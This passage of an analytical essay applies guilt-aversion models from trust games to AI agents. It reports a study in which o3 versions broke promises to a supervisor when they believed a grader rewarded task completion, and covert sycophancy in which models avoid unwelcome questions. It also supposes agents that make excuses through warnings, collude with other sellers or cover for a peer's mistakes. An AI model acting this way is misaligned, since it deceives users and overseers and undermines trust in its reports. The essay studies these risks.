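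Doing a task that it tends to avoid may not be a burden for a model in the way that losing money is for a person. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

Agents that buy and sell things handle real money, but it belongs to their users. If an agent shares that money out of guilt, the user bears the loss, not the agent.

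### Whose expectations count?

In the laboratory, a trustee can usually disappoint only one person. A language model agent that negotiates a purchase has a user who wants a good price, a developer who wants it to follow certain rules, and a seller who wants to be treated fairly. The formula can add up the guilt toward all three, but it doesn't determine how large each theta should be.

Suppose an agent plays the trustee on behalf of a user and has no payoff of its own. If it shares, the user and the trustor get 10 dollars each. If it doesn't, the user gets 14 dollars and the trustor gets nothing. The user expects all 14 dollars, so sharing lets the user down by 4 dollars, while keeping the money lets the trustor down by 10 × beta dollars. If the agent has the same theta toward both people, it shares when beta is above 0.4. For the agent to put the user first whatever the trustor expects,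 its theta toward the user has to be more than 2.5 times its theta toward the trustor.

The user's expectations also affect the agent's choice. If the user expects only 10 dollars, sharing disappoints nobody, so the agent shares whenever the trustor expects anything. Users would soon learn that they get more money by demanding more.

Reinforcement learning adds another party, the grader, an automated process that scores a model's answers during training. A model may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even when its user or developer wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants.

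To separate the two, the researchers trained copies of a model on invented documents that changed its beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

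| How often the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards task completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The supervisor received the same promise in both cases and had the same reason to rely on it. If the model wanted to avoid disappointing the supervisor, or disliked breaking its word, its beliefs about the grader shouldn't have mattered. But for the late version, they made a difference of 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a large gap.

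This is strong evidence that the late version cared more about the grader's approval than about the supervisor, but the result may not hold for other models, because it comes from a single training run and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't intend.

The late version's behavior looks more like guilt from blame than simple guilt, because an observer's judgment seems to matter more than whether anyone is let down. This comparison is an inference, since Højmark and colleagues don't discuss guilt. It is also imperfect, because the observer in the theory is the person who was let down, and she judges what the other player intended, whereas a grader may only check whether a program passes its tests. But neither guilt from blame nor concern about a grader's judgment gives a player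 a reason to cooperate when nobody will find out.

The same method could improve the trust-game test proposed earlier. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which trustors usually expect sharing and another on documents in which they usually expect nothing. This would avoid stating the trustor's expectation in the prompt, where a model might take it as a hint. The copies might still draw conclusions that the researchers didn't intend. In early experiments, models that learned what one authority wanted often assumed that other authorities wanted it too. A model could similarly conclude that sharing is right because people expect it.

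### Can a partner exploit guilt?

Cardella (2016), in *Exploiting the guilt aversion of others*, studied whether people make others feel guilty to benefit from it. The experiment had 222 pairs of students at the University of Arizona, half of whom played a trust game. If the trustor chose to enter, the trustee could be kind, which gave the trustor 10 dollars and himself 4, or selfish, which gave himself 6 dollars and the trustor either 0 or 6, with equal probability. The trustor usually learned which of these two amounts it would be before the trustee chose, and could show him the true amount or hide it, but could not lie. In another version, the trustor had to enter.

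A trustor who wants to make the trustee feel guilty should show him the amount she would get without his kindness if it is 0 dollars, and hide it if it is 6 dollars. This strategy would have increased kindness. Across both versions, trustees were kind 40 percent of the time when they saw that the trustor would otherwise get nothing, 11 percent when they saw no amount, and 6 percent when they saw that she would get 6 dollars anyway.

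Guilt isn't the only explanation. Inequality aversion is unlikely, because the kind choice leaves the trustee 6 dollars behind the trustor. Altruism fits well, because being kind costs the trustee 2 dollars in both cases but gives the trustor 10 more dollars in one and only 4 more in the other. As Cardella acknowledges, a concern for total payoffs could produce the same pattern.

Trustors mostly did not take advantage of this. Seventy percent of those who learned that the amount was 0 revealed it, but so did 60 percent of those who learned that it was 6, a difference that could be due to chance. Cardella suggests that some people feel guilty about making others feel guilty, and that some hope honesty will be rewarded. A company that designs an agent to get the best possible deals may not give it such scruples.

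An agent that takes people's word for what they expect is also easier to exploit. For example, in the trust game without the die, a trustee with a theta of 0.6 shares once beta passes 0.67. The trustor thinks there is a 40 percent chance that he will share, but she tells him 90 percent. If he knew her real expectation, the guilt from keeping the money would be equivalent to losing 2.40 dollars, less than the 4 dollars he would give up by sharing, so he would keep it. If he believes her, the guilt rises to 5.40 dollars and he shares. She gains 10 dollars by lying. He ends up with 10 dollars, when keeping the money would have been worth 11.60 to him after subtracting the guilt that her real expectation justified.

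A low theta limits the damage. When theta is below 1, no claim can persuade a guilt-averse dictator to hand over money. But a claim can still sway the trustee at a theta of 0.6, because the trustor gains 10 dollars when the trustee gives up 4.

A sensible trustee would also learn to discount what people tell him. Suppose half of all trustors put the chance of sharing at 40 percent and half put it at 90 percent, but all of them say 90. If he knows this, his beta is the average, 0.65, which is just too low to make him share. He therefore keeps the money every time, even when the trustor told the truth.

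If the trustor lies about expecting the trustee to share, but is confident that the lie will work, she really does expect him to share by the time he chooses. It is then no longer obvious that he would be wrong to feel guilty. Ellingsen and his coauthors avoided this problem by paying recipients for accurate guesses before the recipients knew that anyone would see their answers. A marketplace for software agents could try something similar, but it would work only until users found out what the guesses were for.

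### Escaping guilt by lowering expectations

An agent can exploit guilt aversion too. Suppose the trustor at first thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the trustee will share. At that estimate, a trustee with a theta of 0.6 would share. Before she decides whether to go in, he warns her that he can't promise anything, and her estimate drops to 60 percent. She still goes in because she expects 6 dollars, compared with 5 for staying out. But his guilt from keeping the money is now equivalent to only 3.60 dollars, so he keeps it.

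The trick fails if she knows his theta, because she can then work out what he will do and stay out. Users of a commercial agent are unlikely to know its theta. Such an agent might do the equivalent by starting every job with a list of warnings and then putting in less effort. Warnings are often honest and useful, which makes it hard to forbid the ones that serve only as excuses.

Even without manipulation, a guilt-averse agent owes little to people who expect little. If a trustor expects little because others have treated her badly, the agent will treat her badly too, whereas an agent following a simple rule of equal sharing would not.

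### When meeting expectations is the wrong thing to do

Trustors sometimes expect things they shouldn't get. For example, a user who shows an agent a business plan may expect praise, and a guilt-averse agent might give it even if the plan is bad.

Models already seem to avoid disappointing people in this way. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The size of the effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the models avoided the subject instead of openly flattering anyone. Guilt aversion could produce this behavior, but so could training on ratings from people who dislike bad news.

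Whether guilt aversion leads to flattery depends on how the developer measures disappointment. Suppose the user expects to earn 100 dollars from a plan that will earn only 20, and could earn 50 from a safer one. If the agent is honest, the user switches plans and ends up 50 dollars short of his expectation. If it flatters him, he ends up 80 short. An agent that minimizes this shortfall should therefore tell him the truth, but one that minimizes the disappointment he expresses in his next message should flatter him. His immediate reaction is much easier to measure, so a developer might end up using it in training.

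Guilt can also make an agent too careful, because the formula counts shortfalls but ignores windfalls. This is why Ann, in the example, chose the safe option for Bob although the gamble paid more on average. An agent that manages someone's savings might avoid good investments for the same reason.

The most serious problem is that guilt aversion can make an agent loyal to the wrong partner. Suppose two sellers have agreed to keep their prices high and earn 10 each. A seller who secretly undercuts the other would earn 14 and leave the other with 2. He would gain 4 but let his partner down by 8, so a guilt weight (theta) above 0.5 is enough to keep the cartel together. Guilt toward the customers doesn't counteract this, because they expect high prices and so aren't disappointed by them, and the formula doesn't count how pleased they would be by a discount.

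The same could happen among agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If one agent expects another to approve its code or stay quiet about a mistake, a guilt-averse reviewer has a reason to go along. The reviewer's developer could counter this by strongly expecting honest reports, but only if the reviewer's theta toward the developer is high enough.

### Can the formula be repaired?

One option is to ignore the unreasonable part of an expectation, as many people seem to do. If the traveler with a theta of 1.5 treats 8 dollars as the most a taxi driver can reasonably expect, she tips 8 even if he expects all 50 of her dollars. But this limit protects better against excessive expectations than against lies about expectations. The trustor who falsely claimed to be 90 percent sure was claiming to expect 9 dollars, which is less than an equal split and sounds reasonable.

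Setting a minimum expectation would protect people who expect too little. If the agent treated every trustor as expecting at least 7 dollars, a theta of 0.6 would make it share with all of them, and warnings would no longer change that. But then expectations would have no effect on its choice in this game, and the developer could get the same result by training it always to share. Relying more on a standard of fairness to correct people's expectations therefore gives a developer less reason to use expectations at all.

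The agent could instead ignore what people say and infer their expectations from the risks they take, as in forward induction. This makes lying riskier, but it favors people who can more easily bear a loss. The inference is also unreliable, since trustors in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment sometimes chose to trust their partner even when they expected to lose money by it.

To prevent collusion, a developer could set theta to zero for any expectation that depends on harming someone else. The agent would then have to recognize such cases, which is easy when two sellers openly fix prices but harder when each has learned to expect the other not to compete. If the agent is too suspicious, it will also betray partners who have done nothing wrong.

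The safest approach may be to put firm rules first, such as honesty and obeying the law, and let guilt influence only the choices that the rules allow. This would rule out lying to users and joining cartels, however much a partner was counting on it. But good behavior would then depend mostly on the rules, which would have gaps of their own. For example, a rule against lying would stop an agent from praising a bad business plan, but the agent could still avoid criticizing the plan by changing the subject.
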